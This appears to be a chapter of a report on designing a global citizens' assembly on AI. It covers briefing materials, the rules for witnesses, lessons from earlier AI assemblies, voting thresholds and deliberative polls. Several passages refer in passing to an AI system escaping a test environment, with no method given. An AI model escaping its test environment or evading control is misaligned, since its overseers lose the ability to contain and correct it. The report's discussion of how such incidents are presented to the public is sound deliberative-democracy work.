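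Each side could fairly object to this page. Supporters of a slowdown might say that Ivanov's result counts against one way of measuring a limit but not others. Doubters might say that a single escape is weak evidence of how often escapes will happen. The committee should give each side a short reply, then ask ten outsiders which side the writer favours. If eight or more name the same side, the page needs rewriting.

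### Letting members call witnesses

Members in 2021 watched the testimonies as recorded videos, which suited people with poor internet connections. They could question experts in only one plenary session, and only two experts took part. When a member wanted to know why a politician from the Cook Islands had spoken only about women artisans, no expert was there to answer. An evaluator also noted that nobody had clearly told the members that other scholars might dispute what they were hearing. This helps explain why many members treated the sessions as a class.

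If an AI assembly has 20 hours for learning, members could spend four on the basics and demonstrations, eight on the four disputes, six questioning witnesses they choose and two on new developments. After the second week, each small group would name the kinds of people it still wanted to hear from. One group might ask for a Chinese engineer, another for a nurse who works with AI or someone paid to label training data. The committee could add a witness with the opposite view but could not refuse a request.

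Twenty groups with three questions each would produce 60 questions, and witnesses might answer 12 in a one-hour session with interpreters. The groups should vote on which to ask live, and the witnesses should answer the rest in writing or by voice message within two days. Curato and colleagues suggest giving each group a volunteer researcher who can explain evidence and look things up. These researchers would have their own opinions, so they should move between groups and publish their answers for everyone to check.

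Asking a professor a hard question takes practice, particularly for someone who left school at eleven, so some citizens' juries train members to question evidence. An AI assembly could begin with a mock witness who makes three obvious mistakes and hides a financial interest, and let the members find all four.

### Developers and other interested witnesses

Developers have test results and incident records that nobody else has, so the assembly needs to hear from them. But they also have more to gain or lose than almost any other witness. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, report seeing organisers ignore this at the European Commission's 2023 citizens' panel on virtual worlds. A Renault director spoke as an expert, and the organisers played a three-minute promotional film by the company without pointing out that it was one-sided or inviting a critic to respond.

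Universities can have interests too. The EPFL AI centre organised the 2025 Swiss assembly, and a professor from the centre gave the main introduction to AI and covered Swiss projects in the field. The members later called for lasting public funding for AI research and listed EPFL first among their examples. Participants in a 2026 event at the University of Edinburgh called for long-term funding to match the importance of Britain's national supercomputer, which the university hosts.

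Neither case proves that the host steered anyone. In a survey before the Swiss assembly, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies, so its members may well have favoured public research from the start. The EPFL AI Center also reports that members rated its neutrality 9.8 out of 11. But members who trust their host this much are unlikely to notice if it influences them, so organisers can't rely on satisfaction scores to rule out such influence.

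Excluding interested parties can also keep members from hearing people they want to hear from. Snohomish County's executive kept county staff out of the assembly to protect its independence. Several members asked why they couldn't hear from the people they were writing rules for, and one of the councillors who sponsored the assembly agreed that staff should have taken part.

A better solution is to let witnesses with a stake in AI testify under strict rules. All witnesses, including campaigners and academics, would begin by naming their employer, their funders and any shares they hold in AI companies. A specialist with no ties to the developers would question each company for ten minutes before the members asked their own questions. At least one American and one Chinese developer should appear. If a company refused to share a test result the members requested, the organisers would record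 the refusal in the briefing booklet.

### Demonstrations and secret evidence

About a third of the members may never have used the internet, and a ten-minute demonstration would teach them more than a page of definitions. The Belgian government opened its 2024 citizens' panel on AI with 15 demonstrations, in fields such as health, defence and job placement. According to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the aim was to give everybody a similar understanding. But the organisers deliberately provided no opening briefing. Petit and Oleart, who also observed this panel, think the demonstrations probably did more than anything else to form the panel members' first idea of AI.

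Presenters naturally choose tasks that work, so members should choose some of the tasks themselves and try them in their own languages. Even an honest demonstration will usually miss a rare failure. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 98% chance that 20 attempts will show none. The presenter should therefore also show recordings of failures and explain how common they are. Presenters can't demonstrate a system far more capable than people, which is the most important system in the debate.

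Facilitators in Snohomish County had members act out a possible future emergency call, in which an AI operator failed to understand that the caller was dealing with a heart attack. A scene like this helps people imagine what is at stake, but it is not evidence of how a real system would behave. The facilitator should explain this limit before the scene starts.

Some of the best evidence on loss of control, such as the details of how an AI system broke out of a test, may be too dangerous to publish. Members need to know only what happened, how serious it was and how sure the investigators are. Three independent specialists, at least one of them sceptical about the danger, could examine the confidential records and tell members whether the records support the developer's account. If no independent specialist can see the records, the organisers should present the account as an unverified claim.

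Some witnesses may need protection as well. Davies's *Brussels workshop exploring options for global citizens assembly on AI* reports a suggestion that contributors on autonomous weapons might have to remain anonymous. The board would then have to check the witness's identity and tell members what kind of organisation the witness worked for, because members can't weigh the interests of someone they know nothing about.

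### Keeping the briefing current

An assembly that had finished its booklet in mid-November 2026 would have missed the whole exchange between OpenAI's leaders and Kaplan over perplexity. Weekly 500-word updates over eight weeks would add 4,000 words, which would cost $24,000 to translate into 40 languages at 15 cents a word.

The committee should include an event only if it could change someone's answer to one of the assembly's sub-questions. For example, it should include another escape but not a new model with a slightly better test score. Two committee members with opposing views should approve each update, since assembly members will probably give recent news more weight than it deserves. Developers could also time an announcement to impress the assembly, so the updates should stop a week before the final vote unless something happens that the board considers an emergency.

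### How earlier assemblies on AI coped

Several groups of non-specialists have already discussed AI policy for between one and six days.

| Event | Participants | Length | Briefing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2024 | 60, by lottery | Three weekends | Demonstrations, then experts answering members' questions | 9 key messages |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40, by lottery | Four days | A main lecture, other expert hearings and a discussion with two members of parliament | 20 proposals |
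| Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 or 40, by lottery | Three weekends | Panels of experts and a list of the AI tools the county uses | 35 recommendations |
| Edinburgh, 2026 | 99, mostly from interested organisations | One day | Expert input | Recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments |

The Snohomish assembly is the most encouraging. The organisers posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and chose 40 people from those who replied, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Only 29 may have taken part. KNKX, one of whose reporters spoke to the group, gives that number, as does Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, which puts the work at about 40 hours. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports 40 members and more than 1,000 hours of work in total. At 40 hours each, 29 people would have worked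 1,160 hours and 40 people 1,600, so the lower count seems more likely.

Some members arrived without knowing what a large language model was, and others worked with AI every day. They heard from law and technology professors, heads of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. Each recommendation needed 80% support, and 35 of more than 50 passed. Those that passed were specific. For example, members wanted staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, humans to make all final decisions, and a board of specialists, residents and employees to oversee the county's systems. A proposal that AI should not replace whole departments failed with 79%, one vote short if all 29 members voted.

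The main complaint was about the agenda. Jessica Rhodes, a member, told KNKX that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations in their spare time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix. The facilitators had reasonably wanted to keep to matters the county controls, but the dispute shows how a briefing can narrow a debate even when members know what they want to discuss.

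The Belgian panel went furthest in letting members lead. Members wrote down their questions on the first day, experts answered them on the second, and the themes the members chose set the programme. The organisers left out technical explanations of how AI works because they saw the members' expertise as social and human. The members' messages covered work, education, deepfakes, the environment and Europe's place in the world. They were less specific than the Snohomish recommendations, partly because the organisers had asked for a vision.

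On a scale of one to five, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 during the Belgian panel, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Petit and Oleart report that the organisers changed the experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" what they saw as too much criticism of AI. More than 40 experts took part, but none came from trade unions or digital rights groups. The members may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, but the choice of speakers may also have influenced them. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much each contributed. The Swiss members also ended up with a more favourable view of AI.

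Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel mostly served to build support for existing EU policy. The organisers did influence the panel, but they don't seem to have controlled it. The members' text describes monopolies in AI as a possible danger to democracy and raises the idea of a tax on robots. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* also acknowledges some distance between the members' concerns and the EU's AI Act.

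The Edinburgh event provides little evidence about lay people. It was a stakeholder assembly, held in March 2026 according to the University of Edinburgh's *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI*. Some members of the public attended, but most of the groups it drew on, including government, the health service, finance and universities, have a professional interest in AI. Participants asked for a legal test of public benefit before private companies could use Scottish health data. They also recommended a standing citizens' assembly on AI for the United Kingdom, which would provide better evidence about lay people.

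Together, the three assemblies chosen by lottery are strong evidence that ordinary people can discuss AI. But they dealt mostly with familiar matters, such as jobs, schools, privacy and public services. None had to decide whether anyone should build systems far more capable than people. Experts disagree on that question, and members have no experience of their own to draw on.

Organisers could test the briefing in February 2027, two months before an assembly would have to open, on 30 people in each of three countries, including some who have never used a computer. After three hours, each person would explain the best argument for the view they reject, and someone who holds that view would judge whether the explanation was fair. If fewer than 20 of the 30 in any country succeeded, the committee would still have a few weeks to rewrite the material.

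## Deliberating, drafting and voting

Once members know enough about a subject, they have to combine a hundred people's opinions into one text. The 2021 assembly did this in 20 sessions, 12 in small groups and eight in plenary, though members also spent much of the plenaries in small groups. Each group had four to six members from nearby time zones, plus a facilitator and a notetaker. Global Assembly later published almost minute-by-minute session plans, which show how the Declaration came about.

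### Twenty sessions in 2021

| Dates | Sessions | Main work |
|---|---:|---|
| 7 to 13 October | 4 | Getting to know each other; causes and effects of the crisis |
| 13 to 20 October | 4 | Possible futures, fairness and human rights |
| 21 to 30 October | 4 | Drafting a text for COP26 and voting on it |
| 1 to 20 November | 2 | Following COP26 and discussing it |
| 4 to 18 December | 6 | Adding to the text and ratifying it |

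In the first session, members drew a childhood dream and held it up to the camera. They told stories about their great-grandparents and described the life they wanted for their great-grandchildren. None of this required any reading, and it probably made later disagreements easier to handle.

Members then practised drafting on a less important text, the rules for their own conversations. Each group suggested principles, a team of editors merged them, and members commented on one draft and voted on the next. The editors used the same method for the Declaration. They wrote a first draft from the groups' notes, revised it after members' comments on 23 and 26 October, and put a third draft to the vote on 30 October. Members voted yes, no or abstain on each statement by private message to their facilitator. Each statement needed a simple majority to pass, and all of them passed.

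The pace was very fast. The draft had at least 18 statements, judging by the numbering of its clauses, and members had 100 minutes to vote on them and choose a title. That left less than six minutes for each statement. In that time, someone had to read it aloud and interpret it, and each member had to give a reason for their vote. On 26 October, the plan allowed 15 minutes for each main section, which would have let each of five members speak for about a minute, with companions interpreting.

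After COP26, members had more control. They chose three further topics (energy, education and the enforcement of climate commitments), and some recorded evidence for the other members. At a plenary on 4 December, they joined mixed groups for the first time. Until then they had heard people from distant regions speak in plenary but had always gone back to the same small group. So the text presented in Glasgow was largely an agreement that editors had assembled from 20 separate conversations, and members from opposite sides of the world had hardly argued over it with each other.

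### Teachers and classmates

Under the plans, facilitators were supposed to encourage members to talk to one another, but this often didn't happen. Members interviewed by Curato and colleagues described the assembly as a classroom or a course, and treated facilitators as teachers and other members as classmates. One member from Latin America was pleased that the "teacher" had praised them. Observers saw facilitators go around the screen asking each person for an answer, "as if there was a graded recitation". A member from Central Africa trusted what the experts and the facilitator said, but nothing the other members said.

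The assembly understandably reminded members of school. Most had joined to learn, and they spent the early sessions reading chapters and answering questions about them. Pre-recorded testimony made this worse because members couldn't question the speakers. Some facilitators felt overwhelmed by the amount of material and spent much of a session reading the booklet aloud. Some also didn't know how members' statements would get into the Declaration, so they would have struggled to explain to members why their arguments mattered.

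Friendliness was another obstacle. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to raise the problem of a Chinese-owned coal plant on their island, but kept quiet to avoid offending a Chinese member of the group. In an assembly on AI, American and Chinese members might be just as careful with each other and avoid the subject that most needs discussion.

The interviews concentrated on disadvantaged members, so they can't show how many of the 98 felt like pupils. But the evaluators saw the same pattern when they observed sessions and read transcripts. They also found some deliberation, for example over how quickly countries should phase out coal. The classroom habit weakens the final text because, if members mostly repeat what they have read, governments learn little from a large majority for a recommendation beyond what was in the booklet.

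Curato and colleagues recommend teaching members about deliberation as well as about the subject. An AI assembly could do this through an exercise on the first day. Each member of a group would receive a different fact about an invented case, such as a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system. The facilitator would know none of the facts, so the group could decide well only if members questioned one another. In later sessions, the notetaker could count how often members replied to one another. If this was rare, the facilitator would need to talk less.

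Experts on call would also help, as long as they didn't become extra teachers. They would join a group to answer a question and then leave. If each of 20 groups asked two questions in a session, and each answer took five minutes with interpretation, the answers would take 200 minutes in total, which four experts could cover in an hour.

To make disagreement easier, members could send their objections privately before a discussion, and facilitators could swap them between groups. That would have let the member with the coal plant bring it up without confronting anyone. Curato and colleagues also found that members were most engaged when making videos about their own lives, some with music and dance. Members of an AI assembly could each record a short video about a decision they would never leave to a machine.

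The facilitators need some freedom too. In 2021 some facilitators called the session plan a "bible" and practised reading it out, though the organisers changed it when facilitators said parts weren't working. Curato and colleagues suggest involving facilitators in designing the plan. Facilitators who had tested the plan on volunteers would know which third of the material to cut.

### The 2026 assembly and its votes

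The 2026 Food and Climate Assembly had only 14 three-hour sessions. According to Mehr Demokratie, professional moderators led working groups that the organisers had again formed by time zone. Global Citizens' Assembly describes three stages based on Three Horizons, a planning method for comparing the present system with a desired future and looking for ways to get there.

In the first stage, "Where are we now?", members combined their own experience with lessons on subjects such as diet and food production. In the second, "Where do we want to go?", they used scenarios to explore conflicts between producing food and protecting the environment. In the third, "How do we get there?", they looked at who would gain or lose from each approach and how to limit the harm. They drafted recommendations only after these three stages. The 2021 members had skipped most of this work when they called for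 a law against ecocide, so doing it before drafting looks like an improvement.

Every call received at least 85% support. Rich Wilson reports in an article for Democracy Without Borders that support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the assembly, and that some of the people who changed their minds came from livestock farming communities.

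If all 105 members voted, 85% support means that at least 90 were in favour and no more than 15 were not. This is strong agreement on each call, but it doesn't show that members agreed on the whole list. If 15 members rejected each of the 22 calls, there would be 330 rejections, or more than three per member. The same percentage could therefore mean that every member rejected at least three calls, or that the same 15 people rejected all 22 and the assembly never persuaded them.

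How the organisers counted abstentions also matters. If 20 members abstained and 73 of the other 85 voted yes, the organisers could report 86% support although only 70% of members voted in favour. Global Citizens' Assembly's summary page for the calls gives no vote counts. The organisation has issued a Methodology and Outputs Report, which it presents as a full account of the assembly, but an evaluation by outsiders would be more credible.

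The 29-point rise is too large to be due to chance. For example, 35 members might have moved towards the position and five away from it. If each of those 40 had been equally likely to move either way, a split this uneven would occur about one time in a million.

This figure doesn't show why members changed their positions. Wilson writes that nobody engineered the shift and that it proved people "get there by themselves" when they have time and evidence. But the organisers chose much of the evidence. Members may also have moved towards what their group seemed to think, or preferred the final wording to the first. These explanations are hard to separate without a similar group of people who answered the same questions but didn't take part.

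The change may also be less dramatic than the figure suggests. If the figure refers to the call that members finally passed, support ended between 85% and 100%, so it must have started between 56% and 71%. Most members would have agreed with the position from the start, and the assembly would have turned a majority into a near-consensus. That is still valuable, especially if it included livestock farmers, but it is different from persuading members who were mostly opposed.

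### How a text can look more agreed than it is

Editors have a lot of influence over how much agreement there appears to be. Global Assembly's guide describes their task as arranging the groups' notes into "distinct streams of consensus", which presupposes that a consensus exists. If eight of 20 groups mention an idea and two object to it, an editor may reasonably put it in the draft. But nobody knows what the other ten groups think, and members who see the idea there may assume that most people already support it.

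The questions that facilitators ask can have a similar effect. After the 2021 members watched a campaigner for a law against ecocide, facilitators were due to ask them whether the world needed "a new law, such as criminalizing ecocide". It is easier to say yes to this than to think of an alternative. Asking what should happen to people who seriously damage nature would have left more room for other answers.

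Putting several proposals into one statement can hide disagreement completely. One clause of the 2021 Declaration combined calls for governments to fund clean energy instead of fossil fuels, use energy more efficiently and tax carbon with a call to deal with overpopulation and overconsumption. The news report *Global Assembly demands climate action* lists the same measures among the Declaration's demands. A member who wanted clean energy but thought that talk of overpopulation blamed poor countries could vote only on the clause as a whole.

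Suppose an assembly on AI votes on a package with three parts. Outside inspectors would test new systems, developers would pay for the tests, and nobody could publish a powerful model for others to download. Each member votes for the package if they like at least two parts.

| Members | Inspectors | Developers pay | No publishing | Vote on the package |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
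| 25 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 15 | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Support** | **100** | **60** | **45** | **85** |

The package wins 85% support, equal to the minimum in 2026, although most members oppose one part of it, the ban on publishing. Voting on each part separately would have removed the ban.

If members vote on every part of a statement separately, they might approve inspectors and then refuse every way of paying for them. Editors should therefore keep together parts that can't work without each other and separate the rest. Any ten members should be able to demand a separate vote on part of a statement. Members should also vote on the complete text at the end, in case the parts they approved don't fit together.

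A high voting threshold can make an assembly seem more united than it is, though it may also guard against weak majorities. In Snohomish County's assembly on AI, all 35 recommendations that passed had at least 80% support because the voting rule eliminated those with less. Anyone who saw only those 35 would think the members agreed about nearly everything.

An 80% threshold also favours doing nothing. If 60 members of a 100-member global assembly wanted a limit on AI development and 40 opposed it, neither side would reach 80%, and the assembly would make no statement on its main question. Organisers would then be tempted to soften the wording until everyone could accept it. It would be better for a statement to pass if more than half of all members vote for it, with abstainers counted in the total. The organisers could reserve the term "broad agreement" for statements with at least 80% support.

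### Secret ballots and minority reports

In 2021 the votes were only partly private. Members sent each vote and a reason for it to the facilitator, whom many regarded as a teacher. Those who needed an interpreter had probably already told their companion how they would vote. Some members may have given the answer they thought was expected.

An automated phone call could read each statement in the member's language and let the member press 1 for yes, 2 for no or 3 to abstain. This would work on an old phone and for people who can't read, and the companion could leave the room while the member votes. Members in countries where the police may be listening would need an encrypted app instead. They could still give their reasons, but separately from their votes and without their names.

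The organisers should publish how many members voted yes, voted no or abstained on every statement, including those that failed. They should also publish each member's full voting record, without a name or country. Researchers could then see whether the same 15 people rejected every statement or different people rejected different ones.

Dissenting members should also be able to write a minority report, because vote counts don't show why people disagreed. The 2021 organisers came close to this. For the session on 26 October, the editors collected objections to the draft under the heading "Consolidated Dissent", and facilitators asked why people might hold these views. Some members thought richer countries shouldn't carry the whole burden. Others said the world already had enough environmental laws and that a new one against ecocide would be useless unless someone enforced it.

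That last objection raised the practical question that, according to Curato and colleagues, the groups hardly examined. The plan gave members only 15 minutes to discuss both it and the rights of nature. An AI assembly should let any ten members write a dissent of up to 200 words and print it directly below the recommendation, where a minister would see it. The dissenters should approve the wording, since editors who wrote the majority's text may not present the case against it fairly.

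### A schedule for an assembly on AI

The schedule below fits 60 hours into eight weeks, with a regional weekend at each end and two online sessions a week in between.

| Week | Hours | Work |
|---|---:|---|
| 1, regional weekend | 12 | Equipment, glossary and practice in disagreeing (7); basics of AI and demonstrations (4); changes to the sub-questions (1) |
| 2 and 3, online | 12 | Four disputes among experts (8); first ideas and requests for witnesses (4) |
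| 4, online | 6 | Questioning the witnesses whom members asked for |
| 5 and 6, online | 12 | Writing and testing proposals in mixed groups (6); topics that members have added (6) |
| 7, online | 6 | New developments in AI (2); comments on the first draft (4) |
| 8, regional weekend | 12 | Debates on disputed points, second draft, minority reports and votes |

This leaves 26 hours for forming, arguing over and voting on answers to the five sub-questions, or only about five hours for each. If the organisers can't add time, members should be free to drop a sub-question in the first week instead of rushing through all five.

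The mixed groups would meet on the Saturdays of weeks 5 and 6, before the editors start writing, so American and Chinese members would argue about a proposal while they could still change it. The editors would later publish a list showing where each group's ideas appear in the draft and which ones they left out. Members could vote to put an idea back.

### One recommendation from idea to vote

The Ethiopian market trader from the earlier example, whose sister died waiting for a doctor, could follow her idea through this schedule. The details and votes here are invented.

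In week 3 she says outside inspectors should be able to stop AI systems, except those that help doctors. The notetaker writes this down with her reason, the facilitator reads it back, and her companion confirms that the note is accurate. It becomes idea 47 on the public list. Five other groups have suggested inspectors, but none has mentioned medicine.

Her group asks to hear from an aircraft safety inspector and a doctor who uses AI. In week 4 the inspector warns that a company could avoid the rules by calling any system medical, since the same model can read an X-ray and write computer code. The doctor is more worried that a sudden stop would leave clinics without tools they use every day.

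On the Saturday of week 5, the trader joins a mixed group with a teacher from China and a nurse from the United States. The nurse suggests that inspectors should be able to stop the training of new systems without switching off the ones clinics already use. The trader likes this but doesn't think it's enough, because her village has no clinic and may need a system that nobody has built yet. The teacher asks whom the inspectors would work for. He wouldn't trust Americans to inspect Chinese companies, and the nurse wouldn't trust Chinese inspectors in American companies.

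The group can't settle this, so it sends the editors one proposal that everyone supports and two that only some support. In week 7 all the members receive the first draft. Someone points out that "stop AI" could mean switching off a phone's translation app, so the editors change it to "stop the training of a more capable system". On the final weekend the members vote on four separate statements.

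| Statement | Yes | No | Abstain | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Inspectors can stop the training of a more capable system until its developer shows that people can control it | 82 | 11 | 7 | Passes with broad agreement |
| Clinics can keep using the AI systems they already have while training is stopped | 91 | 4 | 5 | Passes with broad agreement |
| New systems built for medicine need no inspection | 38 | 55 | 7 | Fails |
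| The inspectors work for an international body | 54 | 37 | 9 | Passes |

The trader votes for all four, but she and 11 others write a minority report on the third, arguing that people in her village, unlike people who already have doctors, can't wait for an inspection. Another group writes one on the fourth, arguing that no powerful country would let foreign inspectors see its most valuable technology. Officials in Washington or Beijing who dislike the international body could point to the 37 members who agreed with them, but would find it much harder to claim that the assembly was divided over having inspectors at all.

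## Deliberative polls and AI-run consultations as larger formats

A hundred people can write a careful text, but if they split 54 to 37 over an international inspectorate, nobody can tell from the vote which side most of the world would take. Two larger formats could help. A deliberative poll can include thousands of people. In an AI-run consultation, tens of thousands of people or more explain their views to a chatbot that asks follow-up questions and sorts the answers.

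### How a deliberative poll works

An ordinary poll records what people think, though they may hardly have considered the subject. A deliberative poll is meant to show what the whole public would think under good conditions, as *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* explains. In October 2023, Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, on a deliberative poll about how AI chatbots should behave. The poll covered Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. This account follows *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024).

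The polling firm YouGov first surveyed 16,344 adults from its panels of people who have signed up to answer questions online. About a third of them, 5,476, said they would like to join a discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and kept the other 1,502 as a control group that would answer the same surveys without taking part.

Participants received briefing materials that an advisory committee had checked, with arguments for and against 38 proposals. Over a weekend they discussed the proposals by video in small groups, and each group agreed on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagreed with one another. The participants and the control group then answered the survey again. 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls completed the process. YouGov weighted the answers so that each sample matched its country on age, gender and education.

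This is much less discussion than an assembly offers. If groups of ten had eight hours for the 38 proposals, each person could speak for little more than a minute on each. Participants also talked only with people from their own country, so Chang and colleagues describe the event as four independent deliberations.

### Working out what the discussion changed

People can change their minds between two surveys because of something in the news. The control group shows roughly how much participants would have changed their minds anyway. In Spain, one proposal was for chatbots to use people's past conversations to improve the service, provided users know about it and can see and delete the history.

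| Spain, average rating from 0 to 10 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 7.32 | 8.15 | +0.83 |
| Control group | 7.33 | 7.17 | −0.16 |
| Participants minus controls | −0.01 | +0.98 | +0.99 |

The participants' rating rose by 0.83 points while the controls' fell by 0.16, so the estimated effect of taking part is 0.99 points. This was the largest effect in Spain, and it is fairly convincing because the two groups started level.

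The largest effect in Germany, 1.01 points, is much less convincing. It concerned a proposal that chatbots should take their information mainly from organisations in the user's own country. The participants' rating rose by only 0.48 points, while that of the control group, who hadn't discussed anything, fell by 0.53, so more than half of the effect came from the control group. The two groups had also started 0.70 points apart. The largest effect in any country was in Brazil, where support for using past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.15 points relative to the control group, but there too the groups had differed from the start.

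Chang and colleagues made 144 comparisons of this kind, 36 in each country. Thirty passed the usual test of statistical significance, compared with about seven expected by chance if the discussion had made no difference. The weekend therefore changed some opinions, but it had no clear effect in about four out of five cases. Those cases are useful too, because an opinion that people keep after hearing the best arguments against it is more likely to last.

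A more serious problem is that the participants were probably keener than the controls, since only 39% of the people invited took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. Subtracting the controls' change in views from the participants' removes any constant difference between the groups, but it doesn't help if keen people would have changed their views more anyway. The organisers sent the second survey only to invited people who had attended. A poll on advanced AI should also send it to those who stayed away, then compare everyone invited with all the controls. Its organisers would need to work hard to get replies. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that in a poll on AI in India, only 271 of the 570 people in the two groups completed the final survey.

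Weighting can give more influence to the few participants who left school early, but it can't add people who are offline to a sample from an online panel. About 60% of the participants in 2023 had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

### Meta's forums from 2022 to 2025

After a pilot on climate misinformation, Meta held five larger forums using this model. The figures below are Meta's, and the one for wearables comes from a newer copy of its list.

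| Date | Countries | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---:|---|
| December 2022 | 32 | 6,488 | Harassment in virtual reality |
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | AI chatbots |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | AI agents |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | AI agents, with five other companies |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 550 | AI glasses and other wearables |

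The 2022 forum is the closest thing so far to a global deliberative poll. Fourteen survey firms recruited social media users, who deliberated in 23 languages, and a control group of similar size answered the same questions, according to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*. China was the main country missing, which would be a serious gap in a poll on AI.

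Support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59% to 71%, the largest shift the lab highlights. Participants wanted protection from bullies, but the proposal would also let a company like Meta see its users' private conversations. Only 43% supported the stronger step of removing spaces where bullying kept happening, up from 39%.

In 2024 Meta turned to countries outside Europe and North America for its community forum. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports that the control group, at 1,033 people, was larger than the group of participants. Participants generally liked the idea of agents that remember earlier conversations, as long as users stay in control. A year later, Meta held a forum with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*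 reports that participants were happy to give agents low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones, though they became more open to these if a person had to approve the final step. The lab has announced another industry forum for 2026.

Opinions shifted more in the forum on wearables. Among its 319 American participants, opposition to glasses that decide when to record rose from 55% to 73% (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Most of the increase came from people who had not taken a side. The share with no opinion fell from 13% to 4% and the share in the middle from 14% to 7%, while support fell only from 18% to 16%. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules for the glasses rose from 63% to 80%. The lab compared participants with a control group only at the start, so nobody can tell how much of these shifts the discussion caused.

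Across the 2023, 2024 and wearables forums, the share of participants with a favourable view of AI's effect on their lives rose in all ten national samples, by between one percentage point in South Africa and 12 in Turkey. Members of the Belgian and Swiss assemblies also came to like AI more, so this may be a common effect of learning about AI, or of learning about it from people who work with it. The effect may not last. Before any discussion, 50% of the American sample had a favourable view in 2023, but only 38% of a new sample did in 2025. Over two years of news and experience, American opinion had fallen by about as much as Turkish opinion rose during a forum.

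Participants also learn a limited amount in a weekend. After the wearables forum, 79% of the Americans could identify the correct description of frontier AI, up from 51%, but only 13% could say what kind of data large language models use, up from 12%. People can judge a pair of glasses without knowing this, but they would find it harder to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a system more capable than any person. None of the five forums asked participants to judge such safeguards.

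### What Meta did with the results

Meta credits the 2022 forum with a direct role in one product change, mute assist, which automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds whose creators choose to use it. After the 2023 forum, Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, presented the published results as something other companies, researchers and governments could use, and promised another forum, which has since taken place.

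Critics had evidently asked for more. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* lists Meta's commitments from 2025. Meta would disclose more about how it used the results and support independent researchers studying the data, while the lab would call past participants to tell them what had happened. Yet Meta's summaries of the 2024 forum and the 2025 industry forum, both updated in March 2026, don't name any product that changed.

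The sponsor and the university also emphasize different findings. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in the five countries broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI" and links this to the company's plans for personal superintelligence. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* gives more weight to consent, privacy, and people's discomfort with agents that complete tasks without telling them. Both readings fit the data, although participants who supported assistants with good memory were not asked about superintelligence.

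### Interviews by a chatbot

In a single week in December 2025, 80,508 users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, talked to an AI interviewer that the company had built on Claude. They lived in 159 countries and were interviewed in 70 languages. The interviewer asked what they wanted from AI, whether AI had provided it and what frightened them, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. Claude then sorted the answers. Anthropic had first tried the interviewer on 1,250 professionals.

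The method has an advantage over a survey because people can say things nobody thought to ask about. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* quotes an American freelancer who got a correct diagnosis with Claude's help after nine years of wrong ones. A rating from 0 to 10 would not have recorded this. But people interviewed this way don't have to respond to anyone else's opinions or reasons. The freelancer, for example, never had to answer somebody who thinks such systems should not exist.

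The questions matter here too. One was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" This is a friendly way to start a conversation, but somebody who wants AI to do less, or nothing, has to reject its premise to answer.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, takes a middle course with its Global Dialogues. Agnew, its research director, describes these as online deliberations held every two months with people from over 70 countries. Participants write their own views and vote on other people's ideas, so they learn what others think without holding a conversation. The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, or about 16 per country, and the organisation says it was not a nationally representative poll.

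The recruiting firm, Prolific, fills the sample in proportion to each region's share of the world's population. If 8.5% of humanity lives in Southeast Asia, so do 8.5% of the participants. In regions where Prolific has trouble finding people, however, it accepts anyone from any country in the region on a first-come, first-served basis. The sample can therefore include the right number of Africans even if they are not typical of Africa's population.

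### Software as moderator and editor

The 6,488 participants of the 2022 forum would have needed about 650 human moderators across 23 languages if they had been split into groups of ten. Stanford instead used software that manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet people to talk, intervenes when someone is abusive and moves the group on to the next proposal. Afterwards, 78% of participants thought that the members of their group had taken part about equally.

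An automated moderator has no opinions to reveal and is less likely than a person to remind participants of a teacher. Even so, 20% of the Americans at the wearables forum agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. They may have meant only that it repeatedly prompted them to consider the other side, which it is designed to do. Organisers of a poll about AI would still have to find out, because a moderator that appears to favour AI would ruin the exercise.

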